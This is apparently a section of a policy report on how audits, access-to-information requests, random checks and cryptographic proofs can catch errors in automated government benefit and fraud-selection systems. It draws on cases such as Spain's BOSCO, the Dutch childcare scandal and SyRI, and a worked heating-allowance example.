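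Sometimes auditors report only after others have exposed the problem. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 because claimants were calling and newspapers were reporting on the suspensions. Its internal auditors identified the oversight failures in December, and the National Audit Office published its findings the following June. Auditors could explain why the safeguard had disappeared, which no individual complaint could have done, but they did not restore anyone's payments. HMRC has told a parliamentary committee that it intends to implement all the recommendations.

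Auditors who rely on an agency's own account can also reach the wrong conclusion, as the Ombudsman did about Robodebt after officials concealed legal advice from him. Direct access to records and code makes such concealment harder, but auditors still have to know which legal advice to ask for.

Even a correct finding may have little effect. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the response of the police and the migration service as "particularly worrying", although the responsible state secretary had promised action. In Sweden, *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, by the parliamentary committee Konstitutionsutskottet, calls the 2020 audit valuable and proposes filing it. The committee presumed that the government would monitor the agencies' work.

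DEWR's delay was more harmful. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice after the outside lawyers raised the problem, and almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It had received draft advice in March 2024, four months before the pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had apparently chosen to let job seekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. Both agencies accepted his recommendations, according to his *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), but he cannot order them to comply.

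Amsterdam acted faster, partly because the testers knew from the start that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. An agency can commit to this kind of rule before launch, when nobody has a running system to defend. For the heating allowance, it could state that the program will stop refusing applications based on any condition that an auditor cannot trace to the Act.

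## What do rights of access to information bring to light?

People can find out about an automated decision by asking for their own file, by requesting government documents, or by reading what the agency publishes on its own initiative. In Spain, rejected applicants and released documents pointed to errors in the software that decides who gets a discount on electricity. In the United Kingdom, a request led a welfare department to release its own evidence that its fraud software treated groups unequally. But agencies often refuse requests or have no records to release, and disputes can last for years. The one in Spain took seven years to reach a final judgment, and the government still did not hand over the software's code.

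### Three routes to the same rule

Personal access, which in the EU rests mainly on the GDPR, gives applicants the data an agency holds about them but nothing about other people's cases. In the heating-allowance example, an applicant who asks for the file may find €11,200 in wages that belong to a son who has moved out. A tenant whose rent includes heating would see an empty "heating bill" field and, if the program logs its steps, the condition that led to the refusal.

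Public access lets anyone request documents about the system itself, such as manuals, specifications, test results, contracts and statistics. A tenants' association could ask for the agency's manual, read that applicants must state the amount of a heating bill, and notice that section 3 of the Act contains no such requirement. It could also ask how many applications were refused only because this amount was missing. But access laws generally cover only existing documents, so an agency that has never counted these refusals may have nothing to send.

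When an agency publishes information about a program, nobody has to request it. A register entry might state that the program "checks whether applicants meet the conditions of the Heating Allowance Act", but the tenants would learn nothing from this, and it would also be wrong. If the code were published, a programmer could find the line that tests whether the field is above zero in minutes, but only someone who had read the Act would know that the line was a mistake.

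| Errors in the heating allowance | Personal access | Public access on request | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scattered wrongful refusals | The wrong entry in one household's file | At most an error rate, if the agency has measured it | The same, if the agency publishes it |
| 400 refusals under the mistaken rule | The empty field in one tenant's case | The rule, and perhaps the number of refusals | The rule, if the agency publishes its manual or code |
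| 2,000 wrongful approvals | The wrong entry, but recipients have little reason to ask | At most an error rate | The same, if the agency publishes it |

People can also pool their files. Suppose that 30 wrongly refused households send theirs to a newspaper, and that they are a random selection of the 4,400. One in 11 of these households is a tenant with heating in the rent, so the chance that at least two of the 30 files contain the same empty field is:

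1 − (10/11)³⁰ − 30 × (1/11) × (10/11)²⁹ ≈ 77%

A journalist who reads the files side by side therefore has a good chance of noticing the pattern without any document from the agency.

### Blacked-out files in the Netherlands

Access to one's own file is of little use if the agency removes the important parts. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. Officials made these decisions, but software had helped to select applications for checks. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small share of the childcare bill, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could add up to tens of thousands of euros over several years.

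Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. The authority often did not tell them which receipt was missing, so they did not know what to send. Some parents received their files only in 2019, with many pages blacked out. The authority had also withheld relevant documents from the courts, so parents could not rely on an appeal to get the missing information. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. In *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

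The tax authority also kept a list of about 270,000 people it associated with possible fraud, most of whom did not know they were on it. A parent who asks for "my file" normally receives what the agency regards as the file, which may not include a risk score or a note in another database. In the heating-allowance example, a complete answer would include every mark that influenced the decision, wherever the agency stores it.

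### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain offers vulnerable consumers a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. People with low incomes, some pensioners and large families can qualify. They apply to an electricity supplier, which enters the household's details into BOSCO, a rule-based system run by the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO checks the conditions and returns a green or red flag. The supplier has to follow this result, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the system (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

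BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check. When it finds that an applicant does not qualify, the supplier sees only the red flag. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that a private company does not need to know why someone failed, since the reason might be the person's income or family situation. But the ministry had not given applicants any other way to learn the reason.

The government argued that BOSCO was merely a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, and the first court agreed. The Spanish data protection agency disagreed in November 2024 and classified the result as an automated individual decision under the GDPR. The agency's view is more convincing, because nobody at the ministry or the supplier examines the case after BOSCO produces a flag. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that the supplier, a private company,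 takes the last step by adding the discount to the bill, so a rejected applicant has to use consumer-protection procedures instead of suing the ministry in an administrative court.

### Errors found without the code

Civio, a non-profit newsroom and campaign group in Madrid, already knew the rules of the discount when it asked about the software. It had found the application process confusing and built a simpler online eligibility checker with Spain's competition authority. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that the checker had helped more than 300,000 people. Dozens of applicants then called to say that BOSCO had wrongly rejected them.

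One type of error affected widows. *Spain*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on the ground of low income. Her income was above the limit, but BOSCO rejected her without considering that she could still have qualified because of her status. Civio also reported that the software asked large families for a form of consent that the regulations did not require.

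The callers' accounts led Civio to request documents, which supported its suspicions. The ministry eventually released a functional analysis, which describes what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant may be in and the program's response to each. Someone who knows the regulations can check these documents against them line by line, much as an auditor would check the agency's manual against the Heating Allowance Act. In July 2019 Civio reported that the software was turning down eligible people and that Civio had worked with the authorities on correcting the faults it had found.

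The first court read the same two documents and called the allegation of errors unfounded. It reasoned that when BOSCO lacks the data for a calculation, the applicant is not refused and can still submit papers. This is a fair answer where data are missing, but it does not obviously cover the widow, whose application BOSCO rejected outright. The Tribunal Supremo does not re-examine facts and mentioned the errors only as Civio's claim, so no court has established how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

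The overall figures cannot settle this either. AlgorithmWatch reports more than half a million rejections, some of which were certainly correct. Civio put the number of recipients at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million people who might have qualified, but many of the others never applied because they had not heard of the discount or could not cope with the paperwork. Estimating BOSCO's errors would require a sample of rejected applications and the facts of each case.

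### Seven years of refusals

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code then in use and any other documents that explained how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not answer, which Spanish law treats as a refusal, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews such refusals.

The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, because a program is neither "content" nor a "document". It also invoked national security, public security, personal data and the state's intellectual property. In February 2019 the Council rejected the security arguments because the ministry had hardly explained them. It ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered a written work protected by copyright.

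In court, the government again cited security, this time with two expert reports. In the first, an official in charge of the ministry's computer systems warned that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach the connected databases. These contain tax data and sensitive details, such as whether an applicant has a disability or is a victim of gender-based violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the official also warned that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The second report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, stated that disclosing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. Civio lost in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024.

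In the heating-allowance example, the program wrongly refuses 400 tenants a year, so a seven-year delay like this one would mean 2,800 wrongful refusals. Civio had the Spanish documents within ten months of its request, long before the judgment on the code, and they were enough to identify specific faults. A requester in a hurry should therefore ask for specifications and test cases separately from the code, so that a dispute over the code does not hold up the rest.

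### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, which Civio no longer disputed at the hearing, and that disclosure could create security risks. But Spanish law allows an authority to rely on such grounds only if the refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The lower courts had not weighed the risks against the public interest in access.

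Copyright carried little weight because its main purpose is to reward authors and let them recover their investment. The state had written BOSCO to perform a public task and was not competing in a market. The authorities could also limit misuse by attaching conditions, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

The court found the experts' security warning too general to justify withholding the source code. The experts had warned that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious, but if that were a sufficient reason, nobody could ever obtain source code from a public authority. Developers can anticipate many risks and design the system accordingly, and outside experts may find flaws that the authority has missed. The court pointed out that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, which also handled sensitive information.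 Civio had not asked for any applicant's data, and the code did not contain any.

Several features of BOSCO strengthened the case for access. It decides on a social benefit for people in a weak position, and they are not told why they failed to qualify. One fault can affect a large number of people, which the court called a multiplier effect. Spain also had no independent authority to check whether such programs worked correctly. The court concluded that the functional description was not enough, because people need the code to verify in detail that the program follows the law. The same is true of the heating allowance. If the manual were correct but a programmer had added the heating-bill condition by mistake, nobody could find the mistake by reading the manual.

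The court wrote that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it left the interests to be weighed case by case. This is more cautious than Civio's statement that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. In another case, a private supplier could have a stronger claim to protect its investment than the state had. The court also noted that BOSCO performs one narrow task, which limited the possible damage from an attack. A case about a system that connects police databases might therefore end differently.

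The confidentiality conditions could also reduce the value of access. The court mentioned them as examples and did not impose any. If the ministry did, Civio could examine the code but might be unable to show it to other programmers, who could then not confirm or correct its findings. The judgment also does not reverse any applicant's rejection. As El Derecho notes, the case concerned access to information, and each rejected applicant still has to challenge their own result. The ruling is not binding outside Spain, as the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) points out in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, though courts elsewhere may find its reasoning useful.

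### After the judgment

Civio wrote in its report on 2025 that it was still waiting for the code at the end of the year and would try to enforce the judgment in 2026. There is no sign that it had succeeded by the end of August 2026. Civio's page of case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, listed the functional analysis, the test cases and the court papers, but no code. Its English *News* page did not announce a delivery either, but this is weak evidence because the newest item there dated from November 2025 and Civio may have reported progress only in Spanish.

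Authorities in Spain often fail to comply with decisions in favour of requesters. From 2015 to March 2025, Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had not followed and 942 that regional and local bodies had not. These totals do not give a rate of non-compliance because they exclude the rulings that authorities followed. Winning a case does not guarantee receiving the documents, and a requester may need to go to court for each.

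### How requests usually fare

Two American studies from 2018 provide early evidence. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests for records to public bodies in 23 states about six prediction programs, used in areas such as policing, criminal courts and child protection. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the prediction rules and a substantial account of how the developers had arrived at them. Many of the others cited agreements with suppliers or had no records to send, because nobody had written down how the program worked or because the supplier had kept the documents.

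Katherine Fink's *Opening the Government's Black Boxes* looked at how US agencies had handled requests for algorithms and source code, and found no consistent practice. Some agencies released the material, while others withheld similar material under exemptions such as the one for trade secrets. Both studies are too old to indicate how an American agency would respond today, but the problem of missing records does not depend on the technology, since an agency that buys a program without its documentation cannot release that documentation later.

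European journalists had a similar experience some years later. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), *WIRED* and Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities about software that selects welfare recipients for investigation. Only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also handed over the trained model when faced with possible court action, and disclosed the training data by accident. With all three, the journalists could vary one characteristic of an invented recipient at a time and see how the risk score changed. The code alone would not have allowed this, because it mainly describes how to train a model, while the weights that produce a person's score come from the data.

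The law on source code also varies between European countries. AlgorithmWatch reports that a French decision in 2015 treated code as an ordinary government document, but that the country's highest administrative court ruled in 2019 against publishing an algorithm that a university used to select students. A German authority released the code of a voting-advice website, but only to the person who requested it. Another German authority let a requester read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at the ministry. Someone reading code on a screen can find a suspicious condition, but cannot run the program on test cases without a copy.

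In the Netherlands, a volunteer for the FSFE asked for the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates, and lost in court. That app is not used to decide on anyone's rights, so the interest in verifying it was much weaker than with BOSCO.

### The British fairness analysis

An agency's internal tests can be more useful to outsiders than its code. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. These advances are loans for claimants who cannot wait for their first payment. Officials make the final decision, so this is automated selection rather than fully automated decision-making.

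In February 2024 the DWP analysed whether the model wrongly selected some groups more often than others, and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A few months later it stated publicly that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because an official looks at each case. However, an official who sees only the selected claims cannot correct an unequal selection. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the results under the Freedom of Information Act, and Robert Booth reported them in December 2024 in the *Guardian* article *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud*.

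No claimant could have discovered this disparity from their own file, because it appears only when someone compares groups. The DWP also blacked out which age groups the model had wrongly selected more often, saying that fraudsters might exploit the information. Statistical significance means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but does not indicate its size, so readers could not judge how many people it affected.

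The documents did show that the DWP had not yet tested the model for bias by race, sex, religion or several other characteristics that equality law protects. A request can establish that such an analysis is missing, even though it cannot produce one, and a charity or a member of parliament can then press for it.

### What registers leave out

A public register could let people ask about automated systems without first having to guess which ones exist. The British government made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central departments in early 2024, but those departments were slow to comply. Booth's article compared an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in the public sector with the nine entries in the official register. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register had grown to 33 records by January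 2025, which was still far from complete. The Dutch register had similar gaps when the Court of Audit examined it in 2024.

In 2025 Spain still had no mandatory national register of algorithms and automated systems, and Civio and other organisations were campaigning for one. A register limited to AI could leave out rule-based programs such as BOSCO and the heating-allowance system, which decide far more cases than many experimental AI tools do.

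Even a complete list of systems would not show whether they work. An entry usually gives a system's purpose, its owner and the kinds of data it uses. Amsterdam had an entry for Smart Check, but it was journalists who published detailed figures on whom the model wrongly flagged. An entry for the heating allowance would be much more useful if it listed each condition with the section of the Act it implements and the number of applicants who failed only that condition. In the audit example, an empty "heating bill" field was the only failed condition in 1,000 of the year's refusals. These included the 400 wrongly refused tenants and 600 households that do not bear heating costs. If the agency published the total of 1,000, a tenants' association would have a reason to ask who these households were.

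### What it takes to use the documents

Code without data leaves important questions unanswered. An outsider with the heating-allowance program's code could find the mistaken condition but not how many tenants it had affected. They also could not find the 4,000 scattered refusals, whose causes lie in the registers and application forms.

Outsiders also need to know which version of the code they have. Civio asked for the code in use in 2018, and a program can change many times in seven years. People applying for the discount need the version in use when they apply, so an agency that releases code should include its change history, with the dates each version was in use.

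According to the European Journalism Centre, which supported Civio with a grant, Civio's team of ten included journalists, developers and specialists in public policy. Civio also had a lawyer who pursued the case through three courts. Few rejected applicants would have had the skills and time to do the same for a discount that, according to AlgorithmWatch, was worth between €85 and €137 a year to people on low incomes. As a control, public access thus depends heavily on organisations that choose to take up a subject. If no newsroom is interested in a small benefit, a faulty rule in it may stay in place even if every document about it is available on request.

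## How do these safeguards help or hinder one another?

The four safeguards can fill one another's gaps. For example, a random check or an audit may find a faulty rule in a small benefit that no newsroom has looked into. But two safeguards that miss the same errors protect people little better than one. The safeguards also conflict, mainly over secrecy. Tax and benefit agencies often refuse to publish how they choose cases for examination, because cheats could adapt. This argument justifies withholding some facts but not others. Cryptographic proofs can show that an agency applied the same secret rule to everyone, but not that the rule was lawful.

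### Which safeguard finds which error

The table below applies all four safeguards to the heating allowance. It assumes that officials check 1,500 randomly selected decisions a year and notice the mistaken rule in 40 per cent of the affected cases they see. Complaints succeed at the original rates, so they correct 6 per cent of wrongful refusals.

The last row changes only the assumption that the heating-bill condition was a mistake. In this case, the agency's managers believe that tenants who pay for heating through their rent do not "bear the cost" of it, and they have written this view into the manual and the staff training. The program applies an unlawful rule exactly as they intended.

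| Error | Explanation | Random check | System audit | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scattered wrongful refusals | Some, by the household, within days. Complaints correct 240 | A few, by an official, within the year. About 30 are in the sample | Common causes only, by an auditor, every few years | One file at a time, by the household, after a month or more |
| 400 refusals under a mistaken rule | Yes, by the tenant, within days, if the letter names the empty field. Complaints correct 24 | Probably (70%), by an official, within the year | Yes, by an auditor, possibly before launch | Yes, by a tenants' association, after months or years, if the agency releases the manual |
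| 2,000 wrongful approvals | Hardly ever, because recipients have little reason to complain | A few, by an official, within the year. About 15 are in the sample | Common causes only, by an auditor, every few years | At most an error rate |
| The same 400 refusals, if the agency defends the rule | Yes, by the tenant, within days, but the agency rejects the complaint. A court may decide after a year or more | No, if the checkers follow the manual | Yes, by an outside auditor who starts from the Act, but the agency may dispute the finding | Yes, by outsiders, who can publicise the rule or support a lawsuit |

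No safeguard covers every row of the table. The random check weakens most in the last row, where the program, the sample and the 400 tenants are the same as before, but the chance of discovery falls from 70 per cent to zero because the checkers now share the managers' view of the law. People who do not take their reading of the law from the agency, such as tenants, outside auditors and journalists, can still find the error.

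### What a second safeguard adds

Suppose the agency also has its system audited, and the audit alone has a 60 per cent chance of finding a fault like the mistaken rule. If checkers and auditors fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. The audit therefore raises the chance of discovery from 70 to 88 per cent.

The gain is much smaller if the checkers and the auditors rely on the same manual. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the manual misleads them both, so that neither finds the fault. If the checkers still find the fault in 70 per cent of all cases and the auditors in 60 per cent, they must find it in 93 and 80 per cent of the cases where the manual does not mislead them. They rarely both miss it in those cases, so the total chance of missing the fault is about 26 per cent, of which 25 percentage points come from the manual.

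| Safeguards in use | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| Random checks alone | 70% |
| Random checks and an independent audit (60% alone) | 88% |
| Random checks and an audit with the same manual (60% alone) | 74% |
| Random checks and a weaker but independent audit (40% alone) | 82% |

The weaker audit adds three times as much as the stronger one that uses the manual. Further checks based on the same manual could never raise the chance above 75 per cent.

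A second safeguard directly corrects few additional scattered errors. Complaints correct 240 of the 4,000 mistaken refusals. A sample of 1,500 decisions contains about 30 of the 4,000, and complaints would have corrected about two of those anyway. Even if the checkers notice every error, the total rises only to about 268. The sample is more useful for finding causes. If nine of the 30 households were refused because a register still listed an adult child who had moved out, the same cause probably lies behind about 1,200 of the 4,000 refusals. The agency could then write to every refused household whose income includes an adult child's wages.

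### How one safeguard improves another

A detailed statement of reasons gives the person doing a random check specific facts to test. If the letter attributes €11,200 of the household's income to an adult son, the checker can phone the applicant and ask whether the son still lives there. If it says only that the income is too high, the checker has to reconstruct the calculation first.

The reasons in the letter can also reveal a fault behind a correct result. An applicant who earns €24,500 is above the €24,000 limit even without the son's wages, so a checker who compared only results would approve the refusal. The outdated register entry would remain and could cause a wrongful refusal the following year if the applicant's own income fell. To keep the check blind, the checker should read the letter only after deciding the case.

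Random cases are also the best ones for testing whether explanations give the real reasons for decisions. Complaints are a poor source of test cases because people who are convinced by a misleading letter do not complain. Suppose staff pick 300 refusals at random, change the facts cited in each refusal letter and run the cases again. If 12 are still refused, about 4 per cent of refusal letters (plus or minus about 2 percentage points) leave out something that was enough to justify a refusal.

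Outsiders can look for contradictions if they can obtain many explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that nobody can expose a false explanation from a single case, but 200 decisions with their explanations give 19,900 pairs to compare. Public access conflicts with applicants' privacy, however, because the decision letters contain incomes and addresses. If the agency blacks out the postcode, nobody can discover that the postcode made the difference. To avoid this problem, applicants can give their own letters to a researcher or a newspaper, or the agency can let researchers read unredacted letters under a duty of confidentiality.

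An audit can trace repeated complaints to a faulty rule so that the agency can correct it. At the original rates, the agency loses 264 complaints a year about wrongful refusals. Of these, 24 are about heating bills. They arrive two a month, perhaps at different desks, and each looks like a single mistake. An auditor who sorts all 264 by the condition the applicant failed will see that one empty field accounts for 24 of them, and can compare that condition with section 3 of the Act. Nobody at the department behind Robodebt did this with the tribunal's rulings on averaging.

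### The German secrecy rule

Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code requires random checks of tax returns, but it also restricts what the public may learn about how the authorities choose other returns to examine. The authorities may not publish details of their risk management systems if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This restriction covers the criteria for choosing returns, while the rules that determine how much tax people owe are public.

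Two associations of German judges objected to the draft in *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme des Deutschen Richterbundes und des Bundes Deutscher Finanzrichterinnen und Finanzrichter* (Lutter and Kreth, 2015). They accepted that the tax administration had an understandable interest in secrecy, but warned that parliament and the courts would largely lose control over how the administration enforced tax law.

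The ministry's explanatory notes pointed to a closed court procedure, in which judges can examine documents the taxpayer may not see. Lutter and Kreth replied that this does not guarantee effective protection, because taxpayers cannot challenge a secret instruction they do not know exists, and a court may not know there is a document to ask for. They also distinguished between facts about the return, such as the type and amount of income, and facts about the taxpayer or tax adviser as a person. If personal facts can affect the assessment of a case, the authority should disclose them at least on request, so that the taxpayer can respond.

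The judges' fear of losing control was only partly justified. State audit courts have since examined the systems and published how many random checks were defective, without revealing the risk criteria. Auditors can therefore exercise some of the control that the public loses through secrecy, but taxpayers still cannot find out why the software picked their own return.

In *Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts*, Neumann (2016) gave the German parliament's finance committee a different objection on behalf of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. He argued that such secrets do not last, because some staff know the criteria and could use them for their own returns or sell them, and the financial reward for a leak is high. The tax authorities must be able to keep working after a leak, he said, so they should keep as little secret as possible and make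 the secret parts easy to replace. He also wanted an independent body with full access to the system and its data, a duty to keep the critical settings confidential, and the power to investigate complaints from taxpayers.

Neumann saw random cases as a way to expose the software's blind spots and any bias in its selection. This requires comparing random cases with those the software chose, so Neumann proposed that 25 to 50 per cent of examined cases be random. That share is demanding for tax offices that have often not properly examined even their current random cases.

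He also described a trade-off between making a model easy to check and making it hard to game. A simple model with fixed criteria is easy to document, but someone who learns the criteria can write a return to avoid them. A learned model that keeps changing is harder to exploit, but also harder for an auditor to check.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used the same argument for secrecy and lost. Its SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked data from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It produced "risk reports" that marked people as worth investigating. This was automated selection, because SyRI did not decide on anyone's benefits.

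Civil-society organisations and two authors sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that used risk profiles to detect fraud. The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use risk profiles (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). But it found that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough.

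The state disclosed only the general structure of the model. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more for less probable ones, and a person whose total fell below a cut-off attracted no further attention. The state kept the indicators secret because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, the responsible state secretary had given parliament the same warning, although many of the factors were already known or expected.

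Secrecy also weakened the state's own defence. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing data, and denied that it was a self-learning system. The Hague District Court could not verify this description because the state had given it nothing to check. It also could not assess the risk of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud with low social status or an immigrant background. Staff looked for false positives before sending out a risk report, but this did not satisfy the court because the method for the final selection was not public either.

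The Hague District Court did not forbid secret criteria altogether. It found the protection insufficient without insight into the model, or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. Several such safeguards were missing: no independent body reviewed a project before it began, the people concerned were not told about a risk report, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in finding fraud.

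In German law, section 88(5) requires random checks and regular reviews of the system as compensating safeguards. A Dutch judgment does not bind German courts, and German tax offices mostly use information that taxpayers have declared for tax purposes. But if a state uses random checks to defend secrecy, it matters a great deal whether officials carry them out.

### Which facts can an applicant change?

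The argument that disclosure helps people game the system is weak for the conditions that decide who receives a benefit. The legislation already states these conditions, and anyone who meets them is entitled to the money. An agency that pays a heating allowance, for example, could not refuse to disclose the heating-bill condition because tenants might adapt to it. The argument applies to the signs an agency uses to choose which cases to examine, and it is stronger when cheats can easily change those signs.

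Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a study by computer scientists and lawyers of how to make automated decisions verifiable, note that people have a reason to manipulate a fact if changing it costs less than they gain from better treatment. They expect less gaming where a fact is expensive to alter or lies close to what the agency wants to measure. In the heating-allowance example, this leads to different answers for different facts:

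| Fact used to choose cases | What a cheat must do to change it | Does publication help a cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Heating bill above a fixed limit | Type a lower number | Yes |
| Unusually low water use at the address | Run the tap | Yes |
| Wages reported by the employer | Persuade the employer to send a false report | Hardly |
| Age or nationality | Usually impossible | No |

In 2005, a Dutch project compared water consumption with the addresses of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities to check their living situation. Low consumption may mean that someone lives elsewhere, but AlgorithmWatch lists other explanations, such as a frugal life, the use of rainwater or a broken meter. Knowing the criterion makes it easy for a cheat to avoid suspicion, but an honest person who does not know it may be suspected without understanding why.

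The last row matters most to the dispute about secrecy. Applicants cannot change their age or nationality to avoid an examination, so hiding these criteria does little to prevent fraud, but it does prevent people from discovering discrimination. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for the facts that outsiders most need to know. An agency could publish the full list of facts it uses and keep only the limits and weights secret.

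### Would random checks deter cheats anyway?

If officials may examine any application at random, even a cheat who knows all the criteria risks being caught. Kroll and colleagues see this as the most intuitive benefit of randomness. Whether the risk deters cheating depends on its size and on the penalty.

Game theorists study this kind of situation as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect. Suppose that a false application for the heating allowance brings €600 if it succeeds. If officials examine it, they always discover the fraud, refuse the allowance and impose a penalty of €2,400. With *q* as the probability of an examination, the expected gain from cheating is:

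(1 − *q*) × 600 − *q* × 2,400 = 600 − 3,000*q*

Cheating is no longer profitable once *q* reaches 20 per cent. Suppose the agency examines 40 per cent of the applications that meet its risk criterion and a random 2 per cent of all others.

| What the cheat knows | Probability of examination | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion is public and easy to avoid | 2% | €540 |
| The criterion is secret, and the cheat expects to meet it with a probability of 50% | 21% | −€30 |
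| The criterion is public, but the cheat cannot avoid it | 40% | −€600 |

Secrecy deters cheating in this example if the criterion is easy to avoid. A 2 per cent random check cannot replace it, because the penalty would have to rise to €29,400 before cheating stopped paying. Penalties that large would be dangerous in a system that also makes mistakes, as Michigan's false fraud findings showed. Randomly checking 20 per cent of all 200,000 applications would also remove the incentive to cheat, but at two hours each, the checks would take 80,000 hours and need more than 50 officials. Making the fact harder to invent, for example by comparing heating bills with suppliers' records, would be cheaper.

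The calculation also shows why legislation should require random checks. If an examination costs the agency €100 and it counts only the €600 it saves by stopping a false claim, examining a group of applications saves money only when more than one in six is false. Without a fixed legal minimum, the agency would stop checking once fraud became rarer than that, and cheating would become attractive again.

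The figures show that an agency should justify secrecy for each criterion rather than for its system as a whole. They do not predict how much fraud publication would cause, because real applicants rarely know these probabilities and many would not cheat even if they stood to gain.

### Proving that one secret rule applied to everyone

Cryptography offers a compromise for criteria that should stay secret. Kroll and colleagues want an agency to be able to prove that it used the same rule in every case, that it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and that nobody manipulated any random choices. People could verify all this without seeing the rule.

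The method starts with a commitment, a short code that the heating-allowance agency computes from its selection program and publishes in the official gazette in January. Nobody can work out the program from the code, and the agency cannot later produce a different program that matches it. In a dispute, the agency gives a court the program and a digital key, and the court can verify that this is the program from January.

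The agency then makes commitments to the data and the result in each case. A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, shows that the January program produces this result from these data. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch and can use such a proof to learn who is richer without revealing how much money either has. Similarly, an applicant can check that the agency used the January program without learning its risk limits. The agency could also prove that the result would have been the same for someone of another gender.

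Random checks need protection too, because an official could repeat the draw until it left out a friend. If the agency calculates the whole draw from one starting number, anyone with that number and the list of cases can reproduce it. Neither the agency nor the applicants should control the number. Neumann wanted an independent body to set it, while Kroll and colleagues recommend combining values from several sources, including one from a trusted outsider and one the agency has committed to in advance.

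Commitments would also make audits more useful. Some American states have used voting software with late updates instead of the version inspectors had certified. If the auditors of the heating allowance approved a program and the agency published a commitment to it, applicants could verify that the agency had used the approved version to decide their cases.

### Proofs for explanations

Similar proofs can cover the explanation of a learned model. *XAudit*, the study of how explanations shorten audits, mostly assumed an honest operator. Two of its researchers later studied dishonest operators. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out that an organisation can use one model to decide and another to explain, or adjust the explanation method's settings until a discriminatory decision looks harmless. They reject relying on customers to detect this by comparing many explanations,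 because it puts the whole burden on the customers.

*ExpProof* requires the organisation to commit to its model in advance. With each decision, the organisation must supply an explanation and a proof that it used that model to calculate both the decision and the explanation. The explanation comes from a version of LIME, whose result depends on which similar cases it tries. To stop the organisation from choosing cases that suit it, the customer and the organisation each contribute a random number to the selection.

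Yadav and colleagues tested this on three public datasets about incomes and credit. For small neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. One version of the method took 1.17 minutes per proof. At that rate, proofs for the heating allowance's 40,000 refusals would take one such server about 33 days a year. This is feasible, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units each. The test does not show that the method would be practical for a language model, which is vastly larger.

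### What the proofs cannot show

All 6,400 wrong heating-allowance decisions would pass these tests. A perfect proof would confirm that the agency refused the 400 tenants under the same rule as everyone else. It would also confirm that the program correctly added up the wages of a son who had moved out, because the proof covers the calculation, not the accuracy of the register. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about software verification in general, that proving a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful.

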